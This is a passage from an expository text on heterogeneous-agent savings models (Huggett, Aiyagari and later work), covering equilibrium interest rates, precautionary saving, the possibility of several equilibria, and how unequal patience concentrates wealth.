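Huggett's rates therefore apply to public debt as well. With no private borrowing, the interest rate would be −7.1% if public debt were worth 4.5 months' income and 4.0% if it were worth eighteen months' income. If people can borrow nine months' income and the government issues debt worth another nine, the rate rises from 2.3% to 4.0%. The government is in effect borrowing on behalf of people who have reached their limit, and its bonds give others a safe way to hold the reserves they want. The equivalence is exact only if people without jobs also pay the tax.

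Höfer asks how many equilibria there are for a given government budget in an economy with a proportional income tax and no private borrowing. The primary surplus τ is tax revenue minus non-interest spending, as a share of average income. For real debt B to stay constant at interest rate r, the surplus must equal the interest on the debt, so rB = τ. A surplus of 2% of income supports a debt of one year's income at 2% interest, or half a year's income at 4%.

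Höfer proves that if the surplus is positive and γ is at most 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, with r between zero and ρ. As r rises, desired wealth rises and the debt that the surplus can support, τ/r, falls, so the two are equal at only one rate. In the previous section's example, nobody saves when r is below 1.5%, and ρ is 4%. A surplus of 2% of average income must therefore support a debt worth between 6 and 16 months of that income.

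### Deficits and several equilibria

In Höfer's economy, which does not grow, a government that spends more than it collects every year can keep its debt constant only if r is negative. If the debt equals a year's income and r is −2%, bondholders lose 2% of a year's income every year, and the government can run a deficit of that size forever. In a growing economy, r only has to be below the growth rate.

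This requires some people to save at negative rates, which they may do to guard against a fall in income. Suppose that savers have log utility and ρ = 4%, and that their incomes switch between 1.5 and 0.5 at a rate of 5% a year. By Höfer's formula, the risk of a fall in income encourages somebody who earns 1.5 and has no wealth to save as much as an extra 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 10% a year in interest would. Such people therefore stop saving only when r is at or below ρ − 10% = −6%.

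The deficit that savers will finance is roughly −r times the wealth they want to hold. It is zero at r = 0, because the debt loses no value, and at r = −6%, because nobody wants to hold any debt, but it is positive in between. A small deficit therefore has at least two equilibria, one with r just below zero and a lot of debt, the other with r close to −6% and little debt. Höfer proves this for γ ≤ 1, and also proves that no equilibrium exists if the deficit is large enough.

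The number of equilibria is normally even, because a curve that starts and ends at zero meets any other level an even number of times, unless it touches that level without crossing it. Kaplan, Nikolakoudis and Violante could not rule out more than two equilibria. Höfer, building on their model, showed that for any even number d there is an economy with d income levels and at least d equilibria.

These equilibria also differ in the price level. Bonds promise money, so their real value is the number of dollars owed divided by the price of goods. If the government owes 100 dollars per person, a unit of the good costs 100 dollars in an equilibrium where savers hold debt worth one unit per person, and 400 dollars in one where they hold a quarter of a unit per person. The same government policy is consistent with both. Savers' total real wealth therefore depends on the interest rate even when the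 number of bonds is fixed.

Real economies also have physical capital. Huggett named capital as an important addition to the model, and noted that the American capital stock was worth about 2.5 years of output. That is more than the eighteen months' income at which Huggett's interest rate is already within 0.2 points of the benchmark, so a similar stock of capital might leave only a small gap. But capital can grow. When savers want to hold more, firms can build more machines, and the return falls only as fast as extra machines become less productive.

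## When savings become capital: Aiyagari's production economy

In Aiyagari's economy, people save by owning machines and buildings, which firms rent to produce goods. The number of workers is fixed, so each additional machine raises output by less than the one before. Firms will therefore rent more machines only at a lower price.

### How much capital firms rent

Firms produce output Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is the fixed total amount of labour, and α is between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 28% if α = 0.36.

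A firm that rents one more unit of capital produces α(L/K)^(1−α) more a year. This is the marginal product of capital, and it falls as K rises. Renting the unit costs r + δ, because the owner expects the interest rate r and must also make good the fraction δ that wears out. Firms keep renting more capital until the two are equal:

α(L/K)^(1−α) = r + δ.

Solving for K gives the capital that firms want at each interest rate,

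K(r) = L × [α/(r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)).

Aiyagari set α = 0.36, δ = 0.08 and β = 0.96 a year, which makes ρ equal to 4.17%. With one unit of labour per worker, the formula then gives these values:

| Interest rate r | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Gross saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17% (= ρ) | 5.4 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 23.7% |
| 3% | 6.4 | 1.95 | 1.25 | 26.2% |
| 2% | 7.4 | 2.06 | 1.32 | 28.8% |
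| 1% | 8.7 | 2.18 | 1.40 | 32.0% |
| 0% | 10.5 | 2.33 | 1.49 | 36.0% |

The gross saving rate is the share of output that people do not consume. In a stationary equilibrium the capital stock is constant, so people save just enough to replace what wears out, δK. The owners of capital receive (r + δ)K, which is the share α of output. Dividing one by the other gives

δK/Y = αδ/(r + δ).

A higher saving rate in the table therefore means that the capital stock is larger and takes more saving to maintain, not that it is growing.

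Returns fall quickly as capital accumulates. At the full-insurance level of 5.4 units of capital per worker, the interest rate is 4.2%. Adding 10% more capital lowers the rate to 3.4%, and doubling capital from the full-insurance level lowers it to slightly below zero.

### Why the two curves cross below ρ

When firms have more capital per worker, they also pay higher wages. This affects saving, because desired wealth is proportional to the wage if savers have constant relative risk aversion and cannot borrow. Dividing both desired wealth and firms' demand by the wage removes this complication. Firms want to rent capital worth

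K(r)/w(r) = α/[(1 − α)(r + δ)]

years of average earnings. With Aiyagari's values that is 4.6 years when r = ρ, 5.1 years at 3% and 7.0 years at 0%.

As r rises to ρ, savers' desired wealth goes to infinity, while firms still want capital worth only 4.6 years' earnings. So just below ρ, savers want to own more capital than firms will rent. As r falls to −8%, where capital would cost nothing to rent, firms' demand goes to infinity while savers' desired wealth stays finite, so firms want more capital than savers will hold. If both quantities change continuously with r, they are equal at some rate in between, and that rate is an equilibrium below ρ.

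The argument asks little of the production function near ρ. K(ρ) has to be finite, which means that the marginal product of capital must fall below ρ + δ once there is enough capital. (Some production functions in which machines replace labour do not satisfy this.)

The savers in the earlier example, with log utility, ρ = 4% and incomes 20% above or below the average, give a rough range for the equilibrium. At an interest rate of 1.5% none of them saves, and at 2% none adds to wealth above 10 years' income. Firms want capital worth 5.9 years' earnings at 1.5% and 5.6 years' at 2%. The ceiling on savers' wealth equals firms' demand at a rate of about 1.8%. At any lower rate, savers would own less than firms want even if all of them were at the ceiling. So the equilibrium rate is between 1.8% and 4%, and capital is between 5.6 and 7.6 units per worker. The rate is probably well above 1.8%,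 because most people's wealth is below the ceiling.

Aiyagari's 1994 article gave an informal proof that an equilibrium exists. Açıkgöz points out that the proof assumed bounded utility and shocks that are independent from one period to the next, and that the economy Aiyagari went on to compute has neither. Açıkgöz's proof, which covers that economy, appeared in a journal only in 2018.

The difficult step is showing that average wealth changes continuously with the interest rate. Average wealth can jump even when the distribution of wealth changes continuously. Suppose one saver in n owns n units and everybody else owns nothing. As n grows, the distribution converges to one in which nobody owns anything, but average wealth is 1 for every n and zero only in the limit. Such a jump could take savers' total wealth past firms' demand for capital without the two ever being equal.

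Average wealth cannot jump as the interest rate changes if one ceiling on savers' wealth holds at every rate, but no such ceiling exists near ρ. Açıkgöz finds a range of interest rates that must contain every equilibrium and over which one ceiling does hold. The range excludes rates very close to ρ because savers at those rates want to hold more capital than firms will rent. Average wealth is therefore continuous over the range, and the crossing argument works.

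Besides the earlier condition on absolute risk aversion, the proof requires that people with the lowest earnings have some chance of having the same earnings next period. It also covers limited borrowing, as long as someone who always had the lowest earnings could pay the interest on the largest permitted debt. The proof allows a negative equilibrium interest rate, although Açıkgöz remarks that this does not usually happen with reasonable parameter values. More than one equilibrium is possible because desired wealth can fall as r rises over part of its range.

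### Computing an equilibrium

No formula gives desired wealth in Aiyagari's economy, so economists again find the equilibrium by trial and error. In the usual version, which Açıkgöz describes, they guess an interest rate instead of a capital stock. A guess of 3%, for example, implies 6.4 units of capital per worker and a wage of 1.25. If savers facing those prices end up holding less than 6.4 units on average, economists try a higher rate next, and if savers hold more, they try a lower one.

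*Transition Dynamics in the Aiyagari Model, with an Application to Wealth Tax* (Mukoyama, 2020) replicates one of Aiyagari's cases, with log utility and variable, persistent earnings. The equilibrium interest rate is 3.41%, three quarters of a percentage point below ρ. At that rate, firms rent about 6.0 units of capital per worker.

Desired wealth is so sensitive to r near ρ that if we simply use it as the next guess for the capital stock, a small error in one guess can produce a huge error in the next. Moving only part of the way from the old guess to desired wealth avoids this, as does keeping a lower and an upper bound on r and repeatedly halving the distance between them.

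The computation also needs a maximum level of wealth, which QuantEcon's example sets at 20 units. When the interest rate is below ρ, such a cap is harmless if it is above the level at which savers stop accumulating. But no fixed cap is high enough for every interest rate up to ρ, so the computed curve of desired wealth flattens out near ρ, where the true curve goes to infinity.

In a second experiment, Mukoyama introduced a yearly tax of 0.5% on wealth and returned the revenue to everybody in equal amounts. Savers' after-tax return barely changed. It was 3.410% in the new stationary equilibrium, compared with 3.412% without the tax. People held less capital, which raised the pre-tax return by almost exactly the amount of the tax. By the formula for K(r), the capital stock fell from 6.0 to 5.6 units per worker.

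This is because savers' desired wealth responds much more strongly to the interest rate than firms' demand for capital does. If the after-tax return had fallen by even a few tenths of a percentage point, people would have run down their wealth until the return recovered. The equal payments also gave everybody a small safe income, which reduced their need for precautionary savings. In this economy, savers' preferences and risks largely determine the long-run return, and technology determines how much capital firms use at that return.

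### Two ceilings on the capital stock

Impatience limits total capital because the return falls as capital accumulates. Once the return is far enough below ρ, people prefer to consume. In the two-income example, this happens before capital reaches 7.6 units per worker.

The price ceiling depends entirely on people's preferences. If they discounted the future at 1% a year instead of 4%, the economy would have at least 8.7 units of capital per worker. With hardly any impatience, it would have at least 10.5, the amount at which the return is zero. People who feared losing their earnings enough might hold capital that lost 4% of its value every year, and firms would then rent 31 units per worker.

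Depreciation imposes a separate, physical ceiling. With K units of capital per worker, 0.08K units wear out every year, and the economy produces K^0.36 units of output from which to replace them. The two are equal when

K^0.64 = 1/0.08 = 12.5,

which gives K of about 52. Any larger stock would shrink even if nobody consumed anything. At 52 units the marginal product of capital is only 2.9%, so the return after depreciation is −5.1%.

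Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a government forced everyone to save all their income, starting from 5.4 units of capital per worker. Capital per worker would reach 31 units after twenty years and 47 after fifty, then slowly approach 52. People's patience and their reasons for wanting wealth would not affect this path.

The physical ceiling on capital is nearly ten times the full-insurance stock, so it is a poor guide to where accumulation stops in practice. The return reaches zero at a fifth of the ceiling. Anyone who argues that returns will stay near some positive rate is relying on savers' impatience, because if depreciation were the only limit, determined savers could drive the return well below zero.

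Both ceilings apply to average capital per worker, so an individual can own far more than 52 units if others own less. If better technology doubled the output from the same capital and labour, the physical ceiling would be about three times as high. That ceiling exists only because the marginal product of capital eventually falls below δ.

### How much capital precaution adds

Aiyagari computed the equilibrium for 24 combinations of risk aversion and earnings risk, assuming that nobody could borrow. Relative risk aversion, γ, was 1, 3 or 5, and the standard deviation of log earnings, σ, was 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.4, about one person in six earns at least 49% more than the typical person, and one in six earns at least a third less. Persistence, the share of a deviation in log earnings that on average carries over to the next year, was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. At 0.9, half of a loss remains after six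 or seven years.

In the 1993 abstract, Aiyagari reported that precautionary saving raises the saving rate by less than 3 percentage points for moderate and plausible parameter values. In the abstract of the 1994 article, he added that the increase could be as much as 7 to 14 points if earnings are sufficiently variable and persistent.

The saving rate and the interest rate determine each other through the formula αδ/(r + δ), so these increases can be converted into interest rates and amounts of capital:

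| Case | Gross saving rate | Interest rate | Capital relative to full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 23.7% | 4.2% | – |
| γ = 1, persistence 0.9, σ = 0.2 | 24.1% | 3.9% | +3% |
| γ = 1, persistence 0.9, σ = 0.4 | 25.5% | 3.3% | +12% |
| Increase of 3 points (limit of the plausible range) | 26.7% | 2.8% | +20% |
| Increase of 7 points | 30.7% | 1.4% | +50% |
| Increase of 14 points | 37.7% | −0.4% | +107% |

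Whether the effect is modest depends on what one measures. An increase of 3 points in a saving rate of 24% sounds small. But it goes with a fifth more capital, and it lowers the return on saving by a third, from 4.2% to 2.8%. In the most extreme case people hold twice as much capital as they would with full insurance and lose a little of it every year. (Whether they would be better off with less is a separate question.)

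Doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the effect on the saving rate nearly four times as large in the two log-utility cases, from about 0.5 points to 1.8. Prudence would lead us to expect roughly this increase, because the extra marginal utility that comes from risk is approximately proportional to the variance of consumption, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance.

### How reliable the figures are

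Other economists get similar results for log utility. With the same parameters, Mukoyama finds a saving rate of 25.2% and an interest rate of 3.41%, compared with Aiyagari's 25.5% and 3.31%. Mukoyama suspects that the small differences arise because Aiyagari found the distribution of wealth by simulating people's histories with random numbers, while Mukoyama directly calculated the share of people at each level of wealth.

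The largest effects are less reliable. Kirkby, who replicated Huggett's tables, also recomputed Aiyagari's. Half of the entries differ from the originals by less than 2.4%, and a quarter differ by more than 7.0%. In an earlier version of that work, Kirkby (2021) wrote that Aiyagari's results are accurate when risk and risk aversion are low but contain "substantial numerical error" when both are high. According to Kirkby (2018), in *Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari Models*, the original figures overestimate precautionary saving in that case, so an increase of 14 points is too large even for the extreme parameter values that produced it. Tracing the error would be hard, since Aiyagari has died and the original code is not online.

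The numbers are sensitive partly because a computer replaces the continuous range of possible earnings with a short list of levels. The list determines how bad the worst outcome is, and people who are very averse to risk save mainly because of the worst outcomes. Aiyagari used seven levels. Using three instead raises the saving rate in the mildest case of the table above from 24.1% to 24.4%, an increase of 0.3 points when the effect of precaution in that case is only 0.5 points. Kirkby's replication used 27 levels of earnings and 1,024 levels of wealth.

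Apart from any numerical error, Aiyagari might have picked unrepresentative parameters. Cozzi (2011) tested this in *Precautionary Savings and Wealth Inequality* by drawing parameters at random. The paper reports eleven experiments, which differed in how likely they made each value and in how much people could borrow. In each experiment, Cozzi solved the model for 2,500 parameter combinations and compared every equilibrium with full insurance at the same parameters. Relative risk aversion ranged from 0.5 to 3.5, β from 0.94 to 0.98, α from 0.25 to 0.45 and depreciation from 3% to 12%. Earnings risk also varied widely.

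When nobody could borrow and all values in the ranges were equally likely, the median increase in the saving rate was 0.8 and the largest was 11. Cozzi mostly describes these figures as percentage changes but in one place calls them percentage points. If they are percentage changes, the largest would raise a saving rate of 23.7% to only 26.3%. Percentage points fit the other evidence better. Mukoyama's log savers have a saving rate 1.5 percentage points above the full-insurance level, a relative increase of 6.5%. Cozzi reports "virtually no cases" as high as 6%, although most of the savers in the uniform draws are more averse to risk than Mukoyama's and about a third face larger shocks. If the figures are percentage points, the largest increase falls within Aiyagari's range of 7 to 14, and the median is well below 3.

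The median depends on the values Cozzi chose to draw from. It was 0.3 in an experiment that made low risk aversion and small shocks more likely, and 1.6 in one that favoured large shocks. The distribution is more informative about the extremes, because it shows that a large effect requires several unusual parameter values at once.

Cozzi also ran regressions to find which parameters matter most for precautionary saving. The size of earnings shocks matters most, followed by risk aversion. More persistent earnings go with slightly less precautionary saving, which is surprising because Aiyagari found the largest effects when persistence was high. The regression fits a straight line and explains about three quarters of the variation when nobody can borrow, so it may miss a more complicated relationship.

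The borrowing limit has little effect in these experiments. When Cozzi let it vary between zero and 2.5 units, roughly two years' earnings, the median increase fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and the largest from 11.0 to 10.7. In Huggett's economy, by contrast, changing the limit from 4.5 to 18 months' income moved the interest rate by 11 percentage points, because credit was the only reserve people had on average. In Aiyagari's economy the average person already owns capital worth more than four years' earnings, so being able to borrow as well makes little difference to how much they save.

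## When lower returns make savers hold more

Although a falling interest rate keeps wealth in check in these economies, some people save more when saving pays less. Somebody who wants 100 next year has to put aside 95 if the return is 5%, but 111 if it is −10%. If enough people respond this way, a lower return leads savers to hold more capital, and the economy can have several equilibria.

### Two effects of a lower return

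Take a saver with 100 today and no income tomorrow, and set β = 1 to remove impatience. If the saver puts aside s, consumption tomorrow is Rs, and another unit saved is worth

R × u′(Rs) = R^(1−γ) s^(−γ).

R appears twice on the left because a lower return has two effects. Each unit saved provides less consumption tomorrow, which is a reason to save less. But the saver will also be poorer tomorrow and so will value each unit of consumption more, which is a reason to save more. The two effects cancel when γ = 1, and the second is stronger when γ is above 1.

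| Saver | Saving if R = 1 | Saving if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 50 | 33 |
| γ = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| γ = 3 | 50 | 61 |
| γ = 3, will also earn 50 tomorrow | 25 | 23 |

The saver in the last row has the same tastes as the one above but saves less when the return falls. A lower return doesn't change tomorrow's earnings, so this saver loses less from it. Lower returns therefore raise saving only if γ is above 1 and people fear having little to live on except their wealth.

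### When there can be only one equilibrium

If desired wealth rises with the interest rate while firms' demand for capital falls, the two are equal at only one rate. Several economists have proved that the equilibrium rate is unique when γ is at most 1, and *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* compares their assumptions. Light (2020) proves this for Aiyagari's economy if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at least 1. It is exactly 1 in the production function K^α L^(1−α). Achdou, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics*, prove uniqueness in continuous time if the intertemporal elasticity of substitution is at least 1. With constant relative risk aversion that elasticity is 1/γ, so the condition is again γ ≤ 1. Toda (2019) proves uniqueness under the same condition in an economy where incomes are constant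 and people's patience fluctuates, as long as they are impatient enough.

Light also studied an exchange economy in *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (2019). If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, riskier incomes lower the interest rate and leave the prices of goods unchanged. Such predictions are much harder to make when there are several equilibria, because the economy might also jump from one to another.

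*Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) gives a more general condition for games with very many players. Applied to saving, it requires that people save more when they are richer themselves and less when others are richer. The second requirement can fail when γ is above 1, because other people's wealth lowers the return, and a lower return may lead each person to save more.

Many applications use a γ above 1. Huggett's savers have a γ of 1.5, and two thirds of Aiyagari's cases use 3 or 5.

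### Economies with three equilibria

Açıkgöz computed the first example of an Aiyagari economy with more than one equilibrium. It uses β = 0.1 and capital that wears out completely every period, values Açıkgöz called "rather extreme". Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, searched more systematically by drawing 24,000 random combinations of patience, risk aversion, depreciation, α, and the size and persistence of income shocks. In half of the draws, they reduced the lowest income to almost nothing, which they call a disaster state.

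After 327 runs with possible numerical problems were discarded, 250 of the remaining runs had exactly three equilibria and the rest had one. All 250 included the disaster state, and none had γ below about 1.49, depreciation below about 0.19 or persistence below about 0.47.

In the disaster state people depend on their wealth, and because the state is persistent, they may depend on it for a long time. The return can never fall below −δ, where δ is the depreciation rate. Aiyagari's savers, with δ = 0.08, can therefore lose at most 8% a year, which leaves little room for a low return to make them save more.

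The three cutoffs come from a search, so they do not prove that other cases are impossible. The frequency, about 2% of the draws with a disaster state, is also not an estimate for real economies. For example, Walsh and Young drew β evenly from the range 0 to 1, and most of those values are far from those economists use for annual data.

Their leading example is less exotic than Açıkgöz's. It has β = 0.97, γ = 2.4, α = 0.3 and persistence of 0.86, though depreciation is 42% per period. At any time about one person in 64 is in the disaster state, and a spell there lasts three periods on average. The equilibria have roughly the following properties, which follow from the paper's estimates of how capital evolves near each of them:

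| Equilibrium | Rental rate (r + δ) | Interest rate r | Capital per worker | Share of output consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | −10% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Middle | 17% | −26% | 2.3 | 24% |
| Low | 13% | −29% | 3.2 | 4% |

Tastes, technology and risks are the same in all three rows. People in the low equilibrium own three and a half times as much capital as people in the high one, although they lose 29% of it every period instead of 10%. All three interest rates are negative, so none of these would be an equilibrium if people could store goods without loss.

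### Moving from one equilibrium to another

Suppose the economy is in the high equilibrium and everybody comes to believe that returns will fall. They save more, because they will need more wealth to get through a disaster. The extra capital lowers the return, so the belief proves correct. Walsh and Young computed paths of this kind between every pair of equilibria in the leading example. The economy takes about 20 periods to reach the high or low equilibrium and much longer to reach the middle one.

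Almost everybody loses when the economy moves to a lower interest rate, because the rise in wages does not make up for the lower return on their substantial precautionary savings. People with very low incomes and almost no wealth gain, because the higher wage is worth more to them than the lost interest. The equilibrium with the highest interest rate is therefore the best for most people, but it also has the most unequal distribution of wealth.

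Contrary to what Walsh and Young had expected, random shocks to economy-wide productivity do not eliminate the extra equilibria in the leading example. The economy stays close to whichever equilibrium it starts from. In a second example, with parameters similar to Açıkgöz's, the middle equilibrium is unstable. If people expect each new interest rate to last forever, a one-period rise in productivity of less than 1% is enough to send the economy to the low equilibrium.

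Real interest rates have fallen since the 1980s, and Walsh and Young suggest that pessimism about returns may have been partly self-fulfilling in this case too. Low central bank rates could have led people to expect low returns and so save more. Walsh and Young concede that their depreciation rate is not standard. People in the low equilibrium also consume only 4% of what they produce, which is hard to recognise in any actual economy.

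### The lowest equilibrium

In the 250 cases, the lowest equilibrium rental rate was nearly always close to α × δ, with a median difference of 1%. The reason is simple arithmetic. Set the wage to 1, so that total earnings equal the amount of labour L, and add up everybody's budget constraint. In a stationary equilibrium total wealth A is constant, so total consumption is

C = L + rA.

When r is negative, part of people's earnings goes to replace what their wealth loses. If they are so afraid of a disaster that they consume almost nothing, all of it does. Setting C to zero and writing q for the rental rate r + δ gives

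A = L/(−r) = L/(δ − q).

With the wage at 1, firms want capital of αL/[(1 − α)q], as in the previous section. The two amounts are equal when (1 − α)q = α(δ − q), which simplifies to

q = αδ.

The interest rate is then αδ − δ, or −(1 − α)δ. For Aiyagari's values of α and δ, it would be −5.1%, with 52 units of capital per worker. These figures match those at the physical ceiling on the capital stock, because nobody consumes anything in either case. In Walsh and Young's leading example, the ceiling is 3.4 units per worker, and the low equilibrium has 3.2. So savers can come close to the ceiling without a government forcing them to save.

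A low return no longer discourages these people from saving, but a negative return still limits how much wealth they can hold. Consumption cannot be negative, so when r is below zero, C = L + rA implies that total wealth is at most L/(−r), whatever people's tastes. Each person's wealth is limited in the same way. Someone who always earned the highest income H and consumed nothing would stop getting richer at H/(−r), where the yearly loss on wealth equals their whole income. At a return of −10%, that is ten years' income.

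### Walsh's proof

Walsh and Young found their equilibria by computer, so a numerical error could in principle have created or hidden a crossing. *Proof of Steady-State Multiplicity in Aiyagari* (Walsh 2026) proves that an Aiyagari economy can have at least three equilibria. The economy in the proof has two income levels, one equal to 1 and the other practically zero.

The first task is to show that savers really do consume almost nothing when the return is low enough. Consider somebody in the disaster state who lives off wealth and consumes a share x of it each period. Let π be the probability of leaving the disaster. If the disaster continues, next period's consumption is R(1 − x) times today's. The Euler inequality must hold even if we count only this one outcome, so

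(1 − x)^γ ≥ β(1 − π)R^(1−γ).

If the right-hand side is greater than 1, no positive x satisfies the inequality, so saving a little more is better whatever share the saver plans to consume. When R is below 1, the right-hand side can exceed 1 only if γ is above 1. In the actual argument, Walsh follows the worst possible run of incomes over many periods and proves that total wealth approaches L/(−r) as the disaster income approaches zero. An equilibrium therefore exists near q = αδ if the right-hand side exceeds 1 at that rental rate.

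The same expression helps to explain a condition for uniqueness by Pröhl (2018), cited by Walsh and Young, which requires β(1 − δ)^(1−γ) to be below 1. The return factor R cannot fall below 1 − δ, so under this condition savers never reach the point of consuming almost nothing. With Aiyagari's β and δ, the condition holds for γ up to about 1.5 but fails at 3 and 5. Of Walsh and Young's disaster-state economies with a single equilibrium, 60% also violate the condition, so violating it does not imply several equilibria. Kirkby checked standard versions of Aiyagari's economy with an algorithm designed to converge to every equilibrium, and found only one in each.

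Walsh establishes the other two equilibria by calculating limits on savers' wealth at a few rental rates and comparing them with firms' demand. The example uses β = 0.3, γ = 3, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, so αδ = 0.27.

| Rental rate | Capital firms want (wage = 1) | Wealth savers want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.95 | at most 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | at least 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | at most 0.46 |
| just below ρ + δ = 3.23 | 0.12 | grows without limit |

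Savers want to hold less capital than firms want to rent in the first and third rows, and more in the second and fourth. Both amounts change continuously, so they must be equal at least once between each pair of neighbouring rows. Walsh computes that they are equal at rental rates of about 0.27, 0.48 and 3.22, or interest rates of −63%, −42% and 232%.

These numbers make more sense if a period is thirty years rather than one. Over thirty years, a yearly discount factor of 0.96 compounds to about 0.3, and depreciation of 7.5% a year wears out about 90% of a machine. The disaster is harder to accept, because it lasts a thousand periods on average and one person in eleven is in it at any time.

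Walsh conjectures that there can be several equilibria only if some of them have negative interest rates. If so, an economy in which people could store goods without loss would have only one equilibrium.

### Savers who distrust their own forecasts

People may also save more because they suspect that the odds of a bad outcome are worse than they seem. Economists model such doubts with risk-sensitive preferences, under which lifetime utility V satisfies

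V = u(c) − (β/κ) log E[e^(−κV′)].

V′ is lifetime utility from next period on, and κ measures the strength of the doubts. As κ approaches zero, V approaches ordinary expected utility. A saver with a positive κ plans for the worst set of probabilities that is not too far from the best estimate, and a larger κ allows for probabilities further away. In effect, the saver multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−κV′) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two outcomes are equally likely and have lifetime utilities of 1 and 2, a saver with κ = 1 gives the worse one a weight of 73%. With log utility and β = 0.96, even a κ of 1 is large, because it corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 26.

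Ma and colleagues put such savers into Aiyagari's economy. When income is independent from one period to the next, greater doubt makes everyone who was already saving save more at given prices, as one would expect. The equilibrium interest rate falls, and if there are several equilibria, both the lowest and the highest rate fall.

When income is persistent, greater uncertainty can reduce saving. In a three-period example, utility is √c, β = 0.75 and R = 1, and the saver starts with 2.08. Second-period income is 1 or 1.56 with equal probability. Third-period income is 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise, it is 9 if second-period income was low and 81 if it was high.

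A unit consumed today is worth 0.347. In the second period people consume their whole income, so an extra unit is worth 0.5 to someone with the low income and 0.4 to someone with the high one. The value of saving therefore depends on how much weight the saver gives to the low income.

| Doubt κ | Gap in lifetime utility between high and low income | Weight on the low income | Value today of a unit saved | Does the saver save? |
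|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63 | 50% | 0.338 | No |
| 0.69 | 0.84 | 64% | 0.348 | Yes |
| 1.10 | 0.45 | 62% | 0.346 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.351 | Yes |

Some doubt makes the saver put more weight on the low income and start saving. But the main advantage of the high income is the chance of earning 81 later, and a more doubtful saver gives that chance less weight. The saver then sees a smaller gap between the two incomes and has less reason to put extra weight on the low one. When κ rises from 0.69 to 1.10, greater doubt directly adds 0.34 to the logarithm of the ratio of the low income's weight to the high income's. The smaller gap subtracts 0.44, so the weight on the low income falls and the saver stops saving. If both incomes had led to the same prospects, the gap would have stayed at 0.25, and greater doubt would always have raised the weight on the low income.

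For the full model, Ma and colleagues split the change in the value of saving into three parts. The first is the direct shift of weight towards bad outcomes. The second is the further shift because greater doubt changes how good or bad each outcome looks. The third is the change in how much an extra unit is worth in each outcome, which is zero in the example because people consume their whole second-period income whatever κ is. Someone who was already saving saves less if the sum of the three parts is negative.

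Ma and colleagues compute a case, with nine carefully chosen income levels, in which saving falls three times as κ rises, by about 25%, 18% and 15%. They also construct an equilibrium example in which greater doubt lowers total saving and raises the interest rate. This contradicts an earlier claim by Bommier and Le Grand (2019) that doubt always increases saving when a higher income now makes a higher income later more likely. For incomes of this kind, such reversals occur only between intermediate values of κ. Any amount of doubt gives a lower interest rate than none, and a sufficiently large κ gives a lower rate than any smaller one.

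When r is below ρ and the earlier condition on absolute risk aversion holds, wealth has the same upper limit for every κ, because doubt changes the weights on future incomes but not the incomes themselves.

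## Unequal patience and unequal returns: who ends up with the wealth

So far, the savers in each economy have had the same tastes, earned the same return and differed only in their luck with income. Such an economy is fairly equal. Stachurski and Toda note that the Gini coefficient of wealth, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything), is 0.32 in Aiyagari's economy and about 0.8 in the data. Differences in patience or in returns can concentrate wealth much more while total wealth stays finite. They can also change the total, because a small group of unusual savers may determine the interest rate for everyone.

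### Patience without risk

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own everything. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for an economy in which nobody can borrow.

This follows from the Euler inequality. In the long run everybody's consumption is constant, so marginal utility cancels out and leaves βR ≤ 1 for every person. Anyone who owns capital is away from the borrowing limit and so has βR = 1. But then βR would be above 1 for anyone more patient, which the inequality rules out. So only the most patient people can own capital. The interest rate equals their discount rate, and everybody else lives on wages.

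Suppose that 99% of people have Aiyagari's discount rate of 4.17% and the other 1% are more patient. With α = 0.36 and δ = 0.08, the long run looks like this:

| Discount rate of the patient 1% | Capital per worker | Capital per patient person | Wage | Patient group's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just below 4.17% | 5.4 | 545 | 1.18 | 17% |
| 3% | 6.4 | 638 | 1.25 | 14% |
| 2% | 7.4 | 740 | 1.32 | 11% |
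| 1% | 8.7 | 872 | 1.40 | 7% |

The patient group owns all the capital in every row. But its share of consumption falls as its members become more patient, because they accumulate more capital and so earn a lower return on it.

The other 99% end up with about the same income as they would have without any patient people. Without patient people, each of them could own 5.4 units of capital and receive 0.23 in interest plus a wage of 1.18, or 1.41 in total. In the last row, they own nothing and earn a wage of 1.40.

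Impatient people do much worse if they can borrow against all their future wages. With log utility, the Euler equation then implies that each person's consumption grows by the factor βR, so an impatient person's consumption relative to a patient person's shrinks by about 3% a year in the last case. It halves every 22 years and approaches zero as a growing share of the impatient person's wage goes to creditors. The borrowing limit prevents this.

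### Patience with uninsured risk

When people face risks they cannot insure against, the impatient may keep some wealth as a buffer. The interest rate must now be strictly below the discount rate of even the most patient group, because the earlier averaging argument applies to each group separately and gives βR < 1 for every group's β. Stachurski and Toda note that their results extend in this way to economies with several types of saver, provided everybody lives forever.

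The size of the group doesn't matter for this bound. As r approaches 1%, the wealth that savers with a 1% discount rate want to hold grows without limit, so their combined wealth does too, even if they are only 1% of the population. In the case above, r is below 1% and firms rent more than 8.7 units of capital per worker, at least 60% more than the 5.4 units in the full-insurance economy where everybody's discount rate is 4.17%. A 1% minority can therefore have a much larger effect than the income risk everybody faces, which alone raised capital by about 10% in Mukoyama's version of Aiyagari's economy.

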